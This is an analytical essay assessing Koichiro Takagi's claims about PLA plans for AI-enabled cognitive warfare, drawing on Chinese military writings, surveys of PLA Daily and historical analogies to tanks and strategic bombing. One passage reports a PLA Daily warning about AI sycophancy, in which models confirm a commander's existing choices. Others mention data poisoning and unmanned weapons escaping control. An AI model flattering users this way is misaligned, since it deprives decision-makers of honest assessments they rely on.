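# Koichiro Takagi on China's plans for AI-enabled cognitive warfare

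## The 2022 article and the Chinese scenario behind it

Cognitive warfare is conflict over what an opponent perceives, believes and is willing to do. The idea is very old, but in recent years officers and researchers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, have tied it to artificial intelligence. Koichiro Takagi, a Japanese colonel, drew attention to their writings in April 2022 in War on the Rocks, an American online magazine on defence. In *New Tech, New Concepts*, Takagi (2022) argued that China intends to use AI to directly influence the minds of enemy leaders and citizens, and so gain Taiwan without a conventional war. He called the idea revolutionary but left open whether AI would turn out like the tank, which helped Germany beat France in 1940, or like the strategic bomber, which achieved less than its advocates had predicted.

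Takagi studied AI and data mining for a master's degree in engineering at Hokkaido University before he joined Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force in 2004. He later wrote operational plans on Japan's Joint Staff and became a visiting fellow at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, as he told The Cognitive Crucible podcast in *#121 Koichiro Takagi on East Asia Security*.

### Stages of war and domains of war

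PLA writers sort modern wars by the resource that decides them. Masafumi Iida, in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022), traces the scheme to a 2013 handbook from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, which lists materials, energy and information as the three elements of war. In mechanized warfare, armies use materials and energy to destroy people and things. In informatized warfare (Takagi writes "informationized"), the side with better information wins. Networks join sensors to precision weapons, and a cyberattack can paralyse a chain of command without destroying anything. The PLA expects intelligentized warfare next, with AI sharing in command and unmanned systems doing much of the fighting. Iida found PLA writers divided over whether this will be a new kind of war or only the highest stage of informatized war, depending largely on how fast they expect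 AI to advance.

A separate scheme sorts war by where it takes place. The physical domain covers land, sea, air and space, the information domain covers data and networks, and the cognitive domain covers human perception, emotion, judgement and will. Takagi matches each new stage of war to a main domain, with intelligentized war fought mainly in the cognitive domain.

The PLA was trying to influence minds well before it took an interest in AI. In 2003 the Chinese government adopted what Western writers usually call the Three Warfares: public opinion warfare, psychological warfare and legal warfare, none of which requires a computer. Legal warfare means using legal argument to justify one's own actions and discredit the enemy's.

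### The reasoning about Taiwan

Takagi's case runs in four steps.

1. **Invading Taiwan is hard and may bring in the United States.** Currents and a shallow seabed hamper submarines in the Taiwan Strait, anti-ship missiles threaten landing craft, and China has too few landing forces to occupy the whole island easily. The PLA has also never fought a modern war. To keep the Americans out, it would probably open with attacks on their forces, networks and satellites, and those attacks could rouse American opinion and start a long war between the two countries.
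2. **Beijing therefore needs a way to win without conventional war.** It needs a new operational concept, meaning a new idea of how to use forces and technology together, because a larger version of the old one leaves the problem in place.
3. **Chinese theorists offer direct control of the enemy's will.** AI and unmanned systems would work on presidents, legislators, commanders and ordinary citizens until they gave way.
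4. **American analysts look at AI as a technology and miss this aim.** Takagi's main example is the Pentagon's 2021 report to Congress on Chinese military power, which defined intelligentized warfare as the expanded use of AI "at every level of warfare" and left out the cognitive domain.

The first step is the best supported, and Takagi draws on a good deal of published work for it. The second shows only that Beijing has a motive to want such an option, which is little evidence that anyone there is building it. It also leaves out the options between invasion and mind control, such as a blockade. Takagi partly concedes the weakness of this step when he writes that Chinese theorists may overrate the idea because their political goals require it.

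The fourth step is overstated. In October 2021, six months before Takagi's article, Pollpeter and Kerrigan published a survey of 52 Chinese articles for CNA, an American defence research organisation. They reported that Chinese writers expect the cognitive domain to grow in importance. In the method they found, militaries would distort an adversary's perceptions by corrupting or blocking its data, algorithms and computers. This differs from the method that interested Takagi, because a commander who trusts false information about the battlefield makes bad decisions without being threatened. American analysts had therefore noticed the cognitive domain, but they had mostly not discussed the coercion of individual leaders.

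Takagi lists four features of intelligentized warfare: better information processing, faster AI-assisted decisions, swarms of unmanned weapons, and the rise of the cognitive domain as the next major battlefield. He admits that much of this overlaps with American thinking. The Third Offset Strategy, a Pentagon programme announced in 2014, already relied on AI and automation. He also considered the United States far ahead of China in the military use of AI. His claim that the Chinese concept is new rests almost entirely on the cognitive domain, and on a very literal reading of what it means to attack there.

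### Pang Hongliang's scenario

Takagi takes an example from a book by the Chinese strategist Pang Hongliang. In it, a tiny unmanned machine, perhaps shaped like a small animal, slips into the room of a president, a member of Congress or a combatant commander (an officer who directs American forces for a region or function). At the right moment it threatens the target or their family and conveys its operators' demands in text, speech or images, and the target gives in. Meanwhile, disinformation discredits the government and prepares citizens to accept the change of policy.

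Takagi does not ask what each step would take. The table sets out what the scenario seems to imply.

| Step | What it requires | Need for AI | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine enters the room | Silent movement, a very small power source, knowledge of the leader's whereabouts | High, if the machine has to find its way without a radio link | Guards find it and keep the evidence |
| It threatens the leader or family | A weapon or drug that works at that size | Low; a human operator could pick the moment | The leader takes it for a bluff or reaches safety |
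| The leader complies | Lasting fear, silence, and the power to change policy alone | None | The leader refuses, tells the security services, resigns or loses office |
| Disinformation prepares the public | Knowledge of the audience, channels to reach it, time | Useful for scale and tailoring, but people can do the work | The public disbelieves it or turns against China |

AI matters most at the beginning and end of this chain. The middle, where the enemy's will is supposed to break, relies only on blackmail. The only element that would directly control a mind is what Takagi's summary calls "some yet-to-be-determined form of mind control", and a method that nobody has specified gives the argument little support.

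Compliance is the weakest part of the scenario, because it has to last. A frightened president can sign an order in a minute, but abandoning Taiwan would take weeks and the cooperation of many people who had no machine in their room. They would ask why the policy had changed. Pang's list of targets may address this, since it includes legislators and commanders as well as the president. But Congress has 535 members, and every added target is another person who might talk. Targets are also easy to replace, since the United States has a presidential line of succession and a president can relieve a commander who starts behaving strangely.

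The disinformation step suggests that secrecy is not expected to hold. In English, Takagi writes that citizens may turn on a country that threatens or kills their leaders in this way. In the more exact Japanese text, the backlash comes if it *becomes known* that the enemy has done so. Propaganda would then have to persuade people to accept a policy that they knew a foreign power had extorted from their president. That is much harder than spreading distrust of a government, and it is difficult to think of a case where propaganda has managed it.

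Takagi writes that Chinese theorists want to attack cognition to avoid the escalation that physical attacks bring. That is plausible for propaganda, but not for a lethal device in a president's room. Takagi himself starts from the premise that strikes on satellites could rouse the American public to war, and a threat to murder the president's family should do so at least as surely. China could not stay anonymous either, because blackmail requires a demand, and a demand about Taiwan would point to Beijing. If the president refused, China would have to back down or kill him, and killing him would give his successor a reason to fight and the public support to do it. Simultaneous threats to the president and several commanders would also look, to whoever discovered them, like the start of an attack on the American chain of command, which also controls nuclear weapons.

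The best reply is that a leader who gives in quietly leaves no one to retaliate, and that even an assassination kills fewer people than a missile campaign. The scenario does avoid escalation if it works immediately and in secret, but if it fails, the likely result is the war it was meant to prevent. That risk is hard to reconcile with a 2019 commentary by Masaaki Yatsuzuka for NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry. He found the PLA preoccupied with managing escalation and keeping conflicts local, because the Party's legitimacy depends on economic growth.

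### What the footnotes support

The Japanese defence ministry's website has a Japanese–English version of *New Tech, New Concepts* with 53 footnotes, so readers can check the source of each claim. Takagi attributes three claims to Chinese writers in the plural but cites only Pang's book for them. He presents direct control of the enemy's will as the "core" idea of intelligentized warfare, one that Chinese thinkers have "clearly stated", citing page 200 of the 2021 Japanese translation. He attributes to "Chinese strategists" the belief that today's information-age strategies will become obsolete, and to "Chinese theorists" the belief that information technology has reached its limits, citing pages 75 to 94 for both.

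Takagi says that Pang is not alone, and that "many Chinese theorists" describe plans to attack the cognition of elites and publics. He cites an article in War on the Rocks by Chris Dougherty, an American analyst. Takagi names no Chinese author other than Pang, though Dougherty's summary of Chinese writing may be accurate.

He could have named several. Iida's paper first appeared in Japanese in October 2020, in the same issue of the same journal that supplied Takagi with his four features, and it contains better evidence than the article he cited:

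- Dong Jianmin, in *China National Defense Daily*, in 2019, made human thought a target of operations. He wrote of controlling the enemy's consciousness and seizing "cognitive supremacy".
- Li Yi, in *People's Daily*, in January 2020, put the core of cognitive confrontation in destroying commanders' ability to decide and their will to resist. His means were cultural communication and the guidance of public opinion.
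- Three authors in the PLA's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, proposed in February 2020 to fit miniature drones with explosives for assassinations, which they considered simple, accurate, safe and cheap.

Most of the parts of Pang's scenario appear elsewhere in Chinese military writing, but none of these three articles combines them. The drone article proposes killing people rather than extorting a policy from them. Li Yi writes about persuasion. Dong comes closest to Pang, but he is just as vague about how anyone would control a mind.

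Takagi was therefore right that other Chinese writers share Pang's view. The word "core" is harder to defend, because most of the debate that Iida describes concerns command, decision-making and unmanned weapons, and the cognitive domain appears as one of several places into which war will spread. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that most of the Chinese writers they studied did not explicitly define intelligentized warfare, and described it mainly as war that uses AI and autonomous systems throughout.

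### Pang's place in official doctrine

Takagi states that Pang's methods are not an official operational plan, and he warns against the well-known mistake made with *Unrestricted Warfare*, a 1999 book in which two Chinese colonels described tactics weaker countries might use to offset American military superiority. The book never became official strategy, but an English edition presented it as China's master plan to destroy America, and journalists and policymakers believed it. Takagi argues that Pang's case is different because Pang was writing about intelligentized warfare as early as 2004, when hardly anyone else was, and the government took up the concept in 2019. He concludes that Xi Jinping "has officially adopted the theory" that Pang had studied for nearly two decades.

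The use of a term is too little evidence that China has adopted the theory. The evidence for adoption is half a sentence in the State Council Information Office's defence white paper of July 2019, *China’s National Defense in the New Era*: "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The term is certainly the right one. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the “New Era”* gives the Chinese word behind "intelligent" as *zhinenghua*, which others translate as "intelligentized". But the half-sentence closes a paragraph on worldwide trends in military technology, from quantum information and cloud computing to stealthy and unmanned weapons. That paragraph doesn't define the term or mention minds or wills. In the next one, the government admits that the PLA has not finished mechanizing and urgently needs to improve its information technology. The white paper seems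 to use the term without endorsing the theory.

Some evidence supports Takagi. Yatsuzuka took the mention in the white paper as a sign that the PLA had reached some consensus on preparing for intelligentized war, and he suspected that a new, unpublished strategic guideline of about January 2019 was written with such a war in mind. He also quotes Wang Peng, a vice chief of staff of the Eastern Theater Command, the PLA command that faces Taiwan. Wang wrote in 2019 that "control of intelligence" would be the strategic core of the new warfare. This is close to the "intelligence dominance" in Takagi's article, and it comes from a senior serving officer. But Wang wanted to achieve this control through automated weapons, unmanned systems, and more use of AI in operations and training.

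Later work has not found the missing doctrine. Bassler and Noon (2021), in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, wrote that the PLA had no definition of intelligentization, let alone a formal plan, and called the theorists' writings "not authoritative". Takagi cites their article, but for another point. Bresnick (2024), in *China’s Military AI Roadblocks*, still found no official PLA guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and thought the vagueness was deliberate. In December of that year, Chai and Hsieh (2024), two researchers at a Taiwanese defence institute, wrote in *The Development and Challenges of China’s Military Intelligentization* only that the PLA might change its strategic guideline from winning informatized wars to winning intelligentized ones.

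Takagi also wrote in his 2022 article that the government first mentioned intelligentized warfare in 2019. That may be right for the term as a name for a form of war, but Xi had already called for the intelligentization of the armed forces in his report to the 19th Party Congress in October 2017. In the bilingual text from CSIS, a Washington think tank, the English reads "speed up development of intelligent military" and the Chinese again uses *zhinenghua*. A Hoover Institution paper translates the phrase as "Accelerate the development of military intelligentization". Takagi nevertheless wrote in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) that the concept "was not mentioned" at the 2017 congress, which is wrong. The official English wording, which obscures the term, may have misled him.

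The correction matters for judging Pang's influence. Xi's phrase appears among instructions on realistic training, combat readiness and joint operations over a shared information network. A few months earlier, the State Council's national plan for AI had listed intended military uses, including command and control, simulation and defence equipment. Yatsuzuka dates the surge of Chinese debate on the subject to after Xi's speech. The leadership therefore first ordered the forces to adopt AI for fairly ordinary military purposes, and most of the theorists then argued about what sort of war would result. Pang had started long before, but Takagi cites no document connecting Pang's book with the order.

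Takagi himself supplied a better model of how a private theory reaches Chinese policy. Speaking to The Cognitive Crucible after his follow-up article of July 2022, *The Future of China's Cognitive Warfare*, he named *Unrestricted Warfare* and intelligentized warfare as the two roots of Chinese cognitive warfare. He said that President Jiang Zemin and senior officers had read the book and been greatly influenced by it, and that the Three Warfares followed in 2003. The book was less private than he makes it sound, since the PLA's own literary press published it. On this account, the government adopted a general idea about opinion, psychology and law but never made the book its strategy. If Pang's work has had the same kind of influence, one would expect the PLA to use AI in its propaganda and its analysis of foreign audiences, but not to build the machine in the president's room. Takagi has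 since moved toward this view. *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan*, which he published in March 2026, calls the intimidation of elites "largely theoretical".

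## What the Chinese military's newspaper says about AI

Takagi's change of view rests largely on his own survey of *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. For his 2025 article in Joint Force Quarterly, an American military journal, Takagi went through everything the newspaper published on military theory in 2023, about 370 articles. A little over a third of them, 132, referred to the military use of AI. He counted four main uses:

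| Proposed use of AI | Articles | Share of the 132 |
|---|---|---|
| Military decision-making | 40 | 30% |
| Unmanned weapons | 27 | 20% |
| Cognitive domain operations | 14 | 11% |
| Situational awareness (knowing what both sides' forces are doing) | 10 | 8% |

About one in nine of the newspaper's AI articles mentions cognitive domain operations, the PLA's usual name for cognitive warfare. The other three uses, which appear in up to 77 articles, would mostly help the PLA fight a conventional war. In 2022, Takagi argued that China wanted AI to avoid fighting a conventional war.

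These numbers are weak evidence about what the PLA is building. They come from one newspaper in one year, and one person sorted the articles. An official newspaper has no reason to print plans for blackmailing foreign presidents, so a secret programme would not appear in the count. Frequency is also a poor guide to priority, since writers return to subjects that are safe or fashionable. Takagi sorted only the articles that refer to AI, so his figures leave out anything the newspaper printed about influencing minds by older means. The survey is more useful as a test of his earlier claim that control of the enemy's will is the core of intelligentized warfare. If PLA theorists generally believed that, more than 14 articles in a year would probably discuss it.

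Technical writing shows a similar pattern, though it can't confirm the 11%. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, covered more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025. The vast majority of the AI research concerned weapons and "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to hitting it. But the review drew mostly on engineering journals, which are unlikely to cover propaganda, and left cognitive warfare to earlier RAND studies.

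### Cognitive operations as targeted advertising

In the operations that Takagi describes from the 2023 articles, the PLA would collect data about a foreign population from the internet, work out what influences each group, and send it tailored messages. PLA writers compare this to the way Western companies use browsing and shopping records to place advertisements. They also compare information to ammunition, which has to suit the target. The PLA would use language models to gauge public opinion and write disinformation, and recommendation algorithms to put deepfakes (convincing fake video or audio made with AI) on people's devices to cause emotional conflict.

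All of this is mass persuasion. Takagi reports no article that proposes elite coercion, which means threatening or manipulating individual leaders, as in Pang's scenario. The articles mention brain–computer interfaces as an example of new technology but don't explain how they would change an enemy's mind. The articles on unmanned weapons come closest to discussing action against a foreign leader. They describe autonomous machines that slip deep into enemy territory to attack "key targets", but the aim is to destroy the targets rather than coerce them.

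In March 2026, Takagi expressed doubts about elite coercion that follow from this reading. He told War on the Rocks that practical uses of AI dominate Chinese discussion, and that PLA writers treat cognitive operations mainly as mass persuasion. He also said that people often mistake China's aim for dramatic "mind control", a misunderstanding his own 2022 article had encouraged. He now sees the central issue as whether China has built AI into its doctrine and planning in a way that speeds up its own decisions or takes the initiative from its adversaries.

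The survey supports most of this, with one exception. Takagi lists situational awareness among the dominant uses, but it ranks behind cognitive operations in his published counts. Those counts cover only 2023, while he dates the essays to 2023–2024, so the second year's essays may have changed the order.

### What PLA writers meant by "cognition" in 2026

More recent Chinese writing complicates this account, because "cognition" often refers to the PLA's own understanding of a battle. On 24 November 2026, *PLA Daily* published a long essay by Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng (2026), *Understanding the Transformation of Cognition in Intelligentized Warfare*, on how commanders and machines would make sense of a battle together. In their account, algorithms correlate data from every domain in seconds, discard what is irrelevant and keep updating a picture of the battlefield. Soldiers, drones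 and command posts all contribute to it, so the rest can carry on if the enemy knocks out a headquarters. The commander chooses a plan that is good enough on the current odds instead of looking for the best possible one.

The essay doesn't discuss persuading an enemy public. Zhang and Meng come closest to discussing an enemy's thinking when they suggest that AI could extract an opponent's habits of command from large volumes of communications data, which would help predict an enemy commander's decisions but not change his mind. A week earlier, Li Shuwu's *Intelligent Technology Enables the Application of Military Theory* (2026) had used the word in much the same way, to mean the understanding of war that PLA theorists could gain from simulations and data analysis.

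Major General Zhu, who heads a PLA engineering university, appears to take the opposite view. He wrote in *China Military Science*, a leading PLA journal, that cognitive warfare would become the basis of advanced combat power, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Chinese Military Theorists Outline the Role of AI in Future Wars* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. This sounds like Takagi's 2022 argument, but Zhu wants AI to put the PLA ahead of its enemy in situational awareness, command decisions and psychological warfare, and only psychological warfare aims directly at the enemy's mind. He recommends gathering battlefield data, mapping the situation in real time, using algorithms to devise the best plans and automating decisions.

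If Zhu uses "cognitive" as Zhang and Meng do, he is mainly predicting that the side that understands and decides faster will win. That reading seems more likely to me, though a summary of a summary is weak evidence for it, and he does include psychological warfare. His article suggests that serious interest in the cognitive domain extends beyond a few theorists.

*An Intelligent Auditory Stimulation System for Cognitive Domain Operations* (2026), in a Chinese journal, applies the term "cognitive domain operations" even to a system that plays sounds to soldiers, presumably the PLA's own, and adjusts the sounds to their physical and mental state. A simple search of Chinese texts for "cognitive" would therefore exaggerate the PLA's interest in manipulating foreigners. Takagi's survey largely avoids this error because he counted situational awareness and decision-making separately.

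### From adviser to commander

The boldest predictions of 2023 concern decision-making. Some writers thought that the AI of the time could offer only decision support, which means helping a commander understand a situation, compare options and plan. But Takagi also found a forecast in three phases:

1. **AI advises.** A language model trained on historical wars answers a commander's questions about similar cases while he analyses his mission.
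2. **AI plans.** The commander enters his guidance, and the model writes the reconnaissance plan, the firing plan or the plan for the whole operation.
3. **AI dominates.** It works through the entire process from planning to combat and makes most of the decisions on the battlefield.

The case for reaching the third phase is based on two comparisons. AI had outscored more than 90 percent of candidates in the American bar exam, so it might also surpass most commanders. Google DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero had taught itself Go without human examples and beaten AlphaGo, an earlier program that had learned from human games. An AI might likewise learn to fight without studying human wars, and then perhaps only another AI could defeat it.

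The exam comparison is still apt, since AI models are far more capable now than in 2023 and the second phase no longer seems remote. The Go comparison is weaker. The rules of Go are complete, so every game a program plays against itself is a real game, but a simulated war is only as realistic as its assumptions about weapons, weather and the enemy. Wang and colleagues found that Chinese engineers lack real data on underwater operations and complex air combat. One of the engineers' remedies is synthetic data, which can reproduce the same assumptions in training.

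According to Takagi, the theorists in *PLA Daily* also warned that unmanned weapons might escape control, that biased data might cause malfunctions, and that an adversary might poison the data. Reconnaissance produces masses of material that nobody has labelled for machine learning, and the enemy's camouflage and deception mix false information with true. Some feared that operations would move faster than politicians could make decisions, so that a crisis would run out of control. Others objected that AI has no ethics or empathy and might kill innocent people indiscriminately.

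They back AI anyway, for two reasons. They expect larger models to acquire abilities that smaller ones lack, as ChatGPT seemed to show, so they think it is a mistake to judge the technology by its present state. They also believe that "first-class armies design war", while second-class armies respond to it. An army that invents the next form of warfare can make its rivals fight by its rules, and the old problems may then stop mattering. One writer compares this to the horse manure that once covered London's streets, which stopped being a problem when cars replaced carriages.

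I find the comparison with manure on London's streets unconvincing for the hardest of these problems, because an enemy will keep trying to deceive whatever AI the PLA builds, and London had no such opponent.

The same belief was current in 2026. *Actively Promoting Innovation in Military Theory* (2026), published in *PLA Daily* on 27 October and online by China Military Online, argued that the PLA would struggle to seize the initiative unless it led in military theory. It called for turning maxims such as "concentrate superior forces" into mathematical models and using simulation to study wars that have not yet happened. But earlier that month, *PLA Daily*'s *Military Rules Come before Algorithms* (2026) had taken a view close to Takagi's own, arguing that a technical advantage does not turn into fighting ability by itself and that new weapons changed war through organisation, tactics and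 command.

### Who gives the orders

The third phase is hard to reconcile with another message in the same newspaper, that a human commander must make the final decision. Jaehwan Lim, a political scientist in Tokyo, searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for combinations of keywords. Lim (2026) reports in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that the number of articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems grew from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025. The number that explicitly reserved the final decision for a human commander grew faster, from 45 to 153. The usual argument is that only a person can bear responsibility for war.

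Keyword counts show only how often a newspaper repeats a formula, and Lim does not claim to know what officers privately think. But the formula has been stable for eight years, so it is better evidence of the PLA's official position than a few writers' forecast that machines will be in charge.

The leadership may want something different. Lim cites a March 2026 article in Foreign Affairs by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who examined thousands of PLA procurement requests. They found prototypes for targeting, cyber operations and decision support, and suggested that Beijing hopes such systems will make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. The PLA has a similar opinion of its officers. Wang and colleagues mention its "five incapables", a list of things officers often struggle to do, such as judging a situation or handling the unexpected.

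Xi has removed many experienced commanders. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. By August, Lim notes, only two of the commission's seven members were left, Xi and a career discipline inspector. Lim sees a contradiction in relying on AI to replace such commanders while insisting that nobody can replace them.

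The PLA could drift into the third phase without ever revising the rule that humans decide. A commander can still make the final decision while software determines which options he sees and how long he has to consider them. If an enemy salvo is one minute away, he can formally approve the recommended plan but has no time to judge it.

### A race in decision speed

Suppose the PLA can find and strike a ship within minutes, while its opponent needs an hour to respond. The opponent can automate more of its decisions, or it can try to deceive the PLA's sensors and software. If it automates, the PLA has a reason to automate more of its decisions too.

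Chinese writers tend to see the United States as the leader in military AI. Bresnick found that many contributors to Chinese journals from 2020 to 2022 worried about lagging behind the American military in AI. In spring 2026, *PLA Watch #18* (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026) noted a rise in PLA commentary on America's wartime use of the technology. Yuan (2026) writes that people expect technology, including military AI, to decide the rivalry between the two countries. His example of AI's growing role in war is the American and Israeli attack on Iran, which killed much of the country's top leadership within hours. This use of AI against an enemy's leaders is part of the kill chain and very different from the one Takagi described in 2022.

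China's progress so far is uncertain. Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up the cycle of observing, deciding and acting, but their review ended in July 2025. They also mention a Chinese television report from January 2026 in which researchers tested swarm software that lets one operator control more than 200 drones.

Speed makes escalation more likely because it removes time to reconsider. A system might classify an American exercise near Taiwan as preparation for an attack and recommend striking first. Zhang and Meng encourage this thinking in their essay because they want commanders to use forecasts to shape events in advance rather than react late. Nouwens, in *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, adds that outsiders would not understand how the PLA reached its decisions or what data the machines had used. An American commander would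 then struggle to tell a deliberate attack from a software error.

The evidence conflicts on how seriously the PLA takes the risk of escalation. Takagi found it among the risks that *PLA Daily* writers discussed in 2023, but Wang and colleagues found little about it in later publications. Engineers writing about missile guidance may leave such questions to others, or the discussion may take place in classified journals. Some Chinese warnings are also aimed at Washington. Wang and colleagues quote researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, who wrote that autonomous weapons would make it easier for a "hegemonic country" to intervene abroad.

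The worry about nuclear weapons is more definite. A New York Times review of over 100 Chinese studies found that military researchers fear American AI could help find and strike China's nuclear missiles (Stanciuc, 2026, *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*). A government that fears losing its missiles has a reason to disperse them early in a crisis or prepare to launch them at shorter notice, and either step could alarm the other side.

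### Bad news and bad data

Fast decisions are only useful if they are based on true information, and the Chinese system gives officers reasons to falsify it. Lim argues that officers who have watched their superiors disappear will report what the leadership wants to hear. Their inflated readiness reports and invented exercise results then become data for the AI meant to correct human misjudgement. New military regulations at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results", so the leadership knows about the false reporting.

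*PLA Daily* covers AI's need for good data and the problem of data fabrication separately. Lim found some 340 articles that connect AI with the quality or management of data. He also found that mentions of data fabrication rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 24 in the first half of 2026. He found none that linked the purges to false reports and the false reports to military AI. Lim accepts that censorship alone could explain the absence of such articles, so it doesn't show that officers have missed the connection, though they can't discuss a remedy in their own newspaper if they can't name the cause.

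The AI may also flatter the commander. Liu (2026) reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that a June 2026 *PLA Daily* article called AI sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, a "severe threat". The article attributed this tendency to training on human feedback and warned that such a model would confirm choices a commander had already made. This can happen in any army, but it is more dangerous where the commander's staff are also afraid to contradict him.

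AI might expose the lies, for instance by comparing a unit's claimed training with its fuel consumption, where sensors provide an independent check and somebody dares to pass on the result. Lim limits his argument to systems that depend on human reports. Software that tracks submarines or recognises ships learns mostly from sensors, so a frightened officer has little influence on it. The PLA's AI could therefore be quite good at finding targets in the Taiwan Strait and still give Xi poor advice on whether his forces are ready to invade.

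## Tanks, strategic bombing and the war in Ukraine as tests of the theory

The quality of an army's readiness reports would matter less if AI could win without a battle. In April 2022 Takagi was unsure whether it could, and whether AI would be more like the tank in the German campaign of 1940 or the strategic bomber that air theorists imagined in the 1920s.

### Germany's victory in 1940

Takagi thinks the operational concept decides wars and the quality of the machines matters less. He warned that the United States and its allies may have built a new Maginot Line, a reference to the French border fortifications that German armour avoided by coming through the Ardennes forest. France had many tanks, and better ones than Germany, but used them to support infantry as in the First World War. Germany massed its tanks in armoured divisions and won in six weeks, though these divisions made up less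 than 10 percent of its troops. Takagi told The Cognitive Crucible that German officers had experimented with tractors in the 1920s because the Treaty of Versailles banned German tanks. *Can China Build a World-Class Military Using Artificial Intelligence?*, which he wrote for the American website RealClearDefense, adds the example of the war of 1870, when Prussia had a better idea of how to use railways even though France's were better.

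Historians accept that the French had better tanks, but some doubt that the Germans had a new concept. In *Blitzkrieg-Legende* (2022), a standard work first published in 1995, the German officer and historian Karl-Heinz Frieser argues that Germany's leaders did not plan the campaign as a blitzkrieg and expected the fighting to last years. According to Newland's *The Germans and the Exercise of Military Power*, Frieser found no revolutionary doctrine. The army still relied heavily on horses. It added tanks and aircraft to its traditional war of movement, and its opponents made serious mistakes. The word "blitzkrieg" caught on afterwards as an explanation for a victory that had astonished the Germans themselves.

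On this account, the Germans owed their success mainly to how they commanded their forces. HistoryNet's *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, a review of Frieser's book, reports that German units usually acted on orders within minutes, while the French usually took at least two or three days. Germany had at least 12 times as many trained radio operators as France. When General Maxime Weygand took over the French army, his headquarters had one telephone, and the switchboard operator went to lunch from noon to two. German commanders also used their own judgement, sometimes to the point of disobedience. Rommel switched off his radios during a night advance so that his superiors could not recall him.

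The reviewer fairly objects that a campaign of surprise and speed that bewildered the enemy still sounds like blitzkrieg, whatever the Germans called it. But on either reading, the tanks won together with aircraft, radio and infantry, so even Takagi's favourable precedent doesn't support the idea that a single technology can bring victory. The Germans also won by defeating an army in the field, which makes 1940 a better precedent for AI that speeds up command and directs weapons than for AI that bends a president's will. Most of the *PLA Daily* articles Takagi later counted were about AI for command and weapons.

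Frieser's account also raises a problem for Takagi's method of looking for the next blitzkrieg in Chinese military theory. An analyst who searched German theory in 1939 for a secret new doctrine could easily have overlooked the radio operators and the freedom German commanders had. The PLA distrusts its officers' judgement, so it seems ill-equipped to give them the same freedom.

### Bombing and the will to resist

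Giulio Douhet, an Italian general, published *The Command of the Air* in 1921. According to Air Force Magazine's summary, he held that wars are won by destroying the enemy's will to resist, and that defeating enemy forces is a poor, indirect route. He expected bombers to attack cities with explosives, incendiaries and poison gas until the people "would rise up and demand an end to the war" (reprinted in Air Force Magazine's *Apocalypse Then*, 2013). The theory Takagi found in Pang's book is similar, with AI in place of aircraft.

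Before 1940, many people would not have distinguished Takagi's two precedents, tanks and strategic bombing. The theory that tanks seemed to vindicate that year had largely been about bombers. *From knock-out blow to blitzkrieg*, an article on the history blog Airminded, cites research by William Fanning on how writers used "blitzkrieg" before the war. They mostly meant a sudden attack, with air power prominent, that would shatter a country's morale and force it to sue for peace within days.

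The bombing of Germany severely tested Douhet's prediction. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey estimated in its summary reports, collected as *Strategic Bombing Surveys*, that air attacks killed at least 305,000 people there and made 7.5 million homeless. Morale and belief in victory declined, but Germans kept working efficiently as long as they had the means. The Survey noted the power of a police state over its people, so Germany is an imperfect guide to how a democracy would react. However, Britain also fought on through the Blitz as a democracy.

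Japan is a harder case. Takagi wrote that no country in the Second World War surrendered "because of strategic bombing". If he had added "alone", few historians would object. Without that word he takes a side in an open dispute:

- The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey (1946) called air supremacy the major factor in the timing of Japan's surrender. It thought Japan would have given up before the end of 1945 even without the atomic bombs, Soviet entry into the war or a planned invasion.
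- Sadao Asada and Richard Frank argue that the atomic bombing of Hiroshima influenced the decision more than the Soviet attack.
- Hasegawa (2007), in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, argues the reverse. The day after Hiroshima, Japan's foreign minister was still cabling Moscow in the hope of Soviet mediation, and the Supreme War Council did not meet until the Soviet Union had attacked.

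The National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *Debate over the Japanese Surrender* (2016) concludes that nobody can say for certain what caused the surrender. Hasegawa himself thinks neither the bombs nor the invasion was a knock-out blow. He writes that Japan's leaders were ready to sacrifice millions more of their people, and that the devastation worried them mainly because it might cause a revolt against the emperor. Douhet had predicted a similar revolt, although none came and Japan was already close to military defeat.

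The most systematic evidence comes from the American political scientist Robert Pape, who examined 40 air campaigns from the First World War to the 1991 Gulf War. In *Hammer and Anvil*, he restates his finding that bombing usually coerces a government only by convincing it that its military plan will fail. The table matches three of his four strategies with roughly equivalent uses of AI and omits the fourth, risk, which resembles punishment.

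| Strategy | Target in an air campaign | Similar use of AI | Pape's finding for bombing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Civilians and their economy | Frightening or demoralising the public | Rarely, if ever, effective |
| Decapitation | Leaders | Pang's machine in the president's room | Rarely effective without other pressure |
| Denial | The forces and plans needed to take or hold territory | Corrupting the data a commander relies on | Most often effective |

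American bombing from 1965 to 1968 failed to stop the guerrilla war in Vietnam. A similar campaign in 1972 killed fewer civilians but helped bring North Vietnam to negotiate, because the North had switched to a conventional invasion that aircraft and South Vietnamese troops could stop. Air University's *Bombing to Win*, a critique named after Pape's 1996 book, faults him for judging air operations in isolation from campaigns on land and at sea. That criticism implies that a single instrument is even less likely to win a war on its own.

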